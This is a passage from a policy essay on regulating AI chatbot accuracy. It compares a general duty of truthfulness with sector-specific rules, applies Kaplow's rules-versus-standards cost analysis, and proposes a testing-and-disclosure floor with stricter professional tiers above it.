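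The technological argument for a single duty is that one model now serves every sector. Wachter and colleagues think a general duty could be built up from existing ones. They find it fairly easy to justify extending a professional's duty to the provider of a tool that does the same job, such as a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. The law does not always extend duties in this way. Makers of medical AI have to demonstrate safety, but the company behind COMPAS, software that American judges have used in sentencing, does not have to meet the standards of fairness and transparency that apply to judges. For general-purpose models, the researchers suggest a general duty might be feasible if a system can work in many sectors that each have a duty to tell the truth.

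One difficulty with adding up duties in this way is that they differ. A broker has to consider the customer's needs, a librarian has to keep accurate records and a lawyer has to look up her cases. A provider that inherited all of these duties would have a tiered set of obligations, each applying in its own setting.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, start from the same fact, that one model can do many things and so creates many different risks, but reach a different conclusion. They reject prescriptive rules that treat every use alike because the uses and risks vary so much. Two more flexible methods are performance standards, which set a result, such as a maximum error rate, and leave the method to the company, and liability, which makes the company pay after the harm. They consider both unlikely to work well for such models because monitoring and enforcement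 are difficult. The lawyer and the consumers show part of the problem, since a regulator would have to know who was asking before it could tell whether a 1% error rate was good enough.

The last argument for a general duty is that many losses are too small for anyone to sue over. Suppose a chatbot gives 2 million people an outdated fee, and each loses £5. The total is £10 million, but nobody would go to court to recover £5. Wachter and colleagues compare such harms to environmental damage, which builds up without an obvious individual victim. This is a good argument for a regulator that can act for everyone affected, but a weaker one for a duty of truthfulness. Consumer agencies already bring cases over small individual losses, and a legislature could let them do the same for chatbot errors under a duty of care.

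### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Whether to have tiers is a separate question from how precisely to write each requirement. Lawyers call a precise requirement, such as a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, a rule. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the details to a judge. *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis by Kaplow (1992), distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides afterwards what a standard required.

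Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards typically cost more to use, because people have to guess what the law requires of them and a court has to settle each dispute. The balance therefore depends on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s to apply, the rule becomes cheaper once the number of uses exceeds

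(R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule costs $2 million to write and $50 to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. After 2,000 uses, the rule costs less in total. Kaplow adds that rules have a further advantage, because people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that rules make more sense as AI spreads through ordinary life, particularly if developers can turn broad principles into measurements. Chatbots answer far more than 2,000 questions, so frequency alone would seem enough to justify rules.

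A specific rule also works only where the questions it covers are alike. "Every case you cite must exist" works because it means the same thing in a divorce and a patent dispute. A rule for what a chatbot must tell people about pensions would have to allow for the country, the tax year, and the person's age and health. Lawmakers could write such rules, but each would cover fewer conversations and might need changing after the next budget.

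*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how many distinctions a law draws from whether its content is set before or after people act. A general duty could therefore be a rule, and tiers could consist entirely of standards.

| | Content fixed in advance | Content decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **The same for every use** | No more than 1% of factual answers may be wrong | Providers must take reasonable care that answers are true |
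| **Different for each use** | An acne service may not prescribe to anyone who is pregnant | A doctor must act as a competent doctor would |

The requirement in the top left is the hardest to defend because, although it is easy to understand, it fits both the lawyer and the consumers badly. The pregnancy rule in the bottom left is worth having because the situation recurs, the answer rarely changes and a mistake could be grave. The top right is close to what most people seem to want from a general duty, but it leaves a court to decide later what reasonable care means for a question about Napoleon.

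Rules about AI can also go out of date before they have justified the effort of writing them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered this problem for the safety of the most advanced models, not for accuracy. They recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision, building regulators' skills and moving towards specific rules over time. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to invent better practices. They accept that more rules might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

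The assumptions hold for some accuracy problems but not others. Everyone understands what is wrong with an invented citation, and judges can recognise one without developers' help, so there is little reason to delay a rule. But nobody yet knows the best way to test a chatbot's advice to worried patients. The FDA's 26 open questions about generative AI suggest that it would be guessing if it set an accuracy figure now.

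*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) argues that an AI system can learn a standard from past legal decisions and apply it in advance, whereas a person often has to wait for a court to settle what the standard means. If so, standards would become much cheaper to follow, and Kaplow's cost comparison would favour them more often. A model trained on thousands of disputes about unsuitable investments might well identify a leveraged fund as unsuitable for someone who needs her money in two years. The saving would be smaller where there are few decisions to learn from, as with chatbots themselves. A regulator would also still have to test whether the model had learned the standard correctly, and a court would not be bound by the model's interpretation.

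### A general floor with stricter tiers above it

The two approaches can be combined. A modest duty would apply to every commercial AI system that answers factual questions, and the existing duties of brokers, doctors, lawyers and others would still apply on top of it. *Truthful AI* suggested a similar arrangement in 2021, though its minimum standard concerned the truthfulness of the answers themselves.

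The work of Coglianese and Crum points to a different kind of minimum. They favour management-based regulation, which requires a company to find and control its own risks and has worked in other fields where the risks vary widely. American seafood processors, for example, have to identify the hazards in their own plants and plan controls for them, because a cannery and an oyster packer have different problems. A floor for AI answers on this model could require a provider to do five things:

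- test the system's accuracy on the questions people really ask, separately for each major subject and country, and with human users where errors could do serious harm
- publish the results with a clear account of what it counted as an error, as Texas required of Pieces Technologies if it advertised an accuracy figure
- train and test the system to admit doubt, so that a confident guess never scores better than an honest "I don't know"
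- give people a way to report errors, and correct those it can confirm
- tell users when a regulated firm would owe them more, for instance a suitable recommendation or access to an ombudsman

The duty to correct errors has a precedent in the German autocomplete case. Once someone had reported an unlawful suggestion, Google had to prevent similar ones in future. Wachter and colleagues think the equivalent for a language model would be further training to remove a known error. This training may not remove the error for every wording of a question, so the law could require reasonable efforts and a record of them.

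In the example of the man in Leeds, a provider that tested British pension questions with real people would probably find that many of them came away unaware of the tax on the other three-quarters. Under this duty, the provider would be in breach if it had never run such tests, or if it knew the result and did nothing. A regulator could establish either from the provider's records without ruling on whether the sentence about the tax-free quarter was true. This would also lessen the free-speech problem in the United States.

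The man would not get his money back under the floor alone. If his pension company's assistant gave the same answer, he could still complain to the ombudsman, because the stricter tier would apply to the company as it does now. But the floor might help people who sue. If every provider had to keep test records, a claimant like Mark Walters could compare them to show what a careful AI company does. Providers would use the same records to argue, sometimes correctly, that they had been careful.

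### Whether the floor would be too weak or too strict

The most serious objection is that no version of the floor can be both general and useful. Suppose a provider tests its system on 500 pension questions, finds that 9% of the answers are wrong, publishes the figure and changes nothing. If that is enough to comply, the floor requires little more than paperwork. Otherwise, the regulator has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and for whom. It would then have to set either the single limit that suited neither the lawyer nor the consumers, or a separate limit for each use, which would amount to a tiered system.

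The regulator could partly address this by asking whether the provider had ignored an improvement that was clearly worth its cost. In the earlier example, $30,000 of computing would have saved consumers $50,000, and a provider that knew this and declined would have to justify its decision. Under the same test, the provider would not have to improve the lawyer's version. But the regulator would need reliable figures for harm and cost, most of which only the provider has, and the provider would have a strong incentive to overstate the cost.

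The floor would therefore depend heavily on who enforced it. Coglianese and Crum warn that regulators of such systems will need money, very capable staff and constant vigilance, even more than regulators in other fields do. Experience with the GDPR is discouraging, because its accuracy duty already applies to personal data in general, yet the Irish regulator had still not decided the Holmen complaint after 20 months. A floor that covered every subject would produce many more complaints, most of them about answers less shocking than the false murder claim in that case.

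In comments to the White House's science and technology office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommended applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while gathering evidence, because some costs of regulation are irreversible and better information may arrive later. That argument is reasonable against a fixed error limit but less persuasive against a duty to test, because outsiders have gathered little of the evidence ICLE wants to wait for. The latest Which? test of chatbots' money answers used 15 questions. Providers have far more data on what people ask and how often the answers are wrong, but little reason to publish it unprompted.

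A legislature could still limit the harm if the minimum standard proved to be a mistake. It could apply the standard first to the few largest providers and give it an expiry date, much as Utah limits the first term of its AI pilots to 12 months. Lawmakers would then have to review the published error rates before renewing the standard, and could drop requirements that had come to produce only paperwork.
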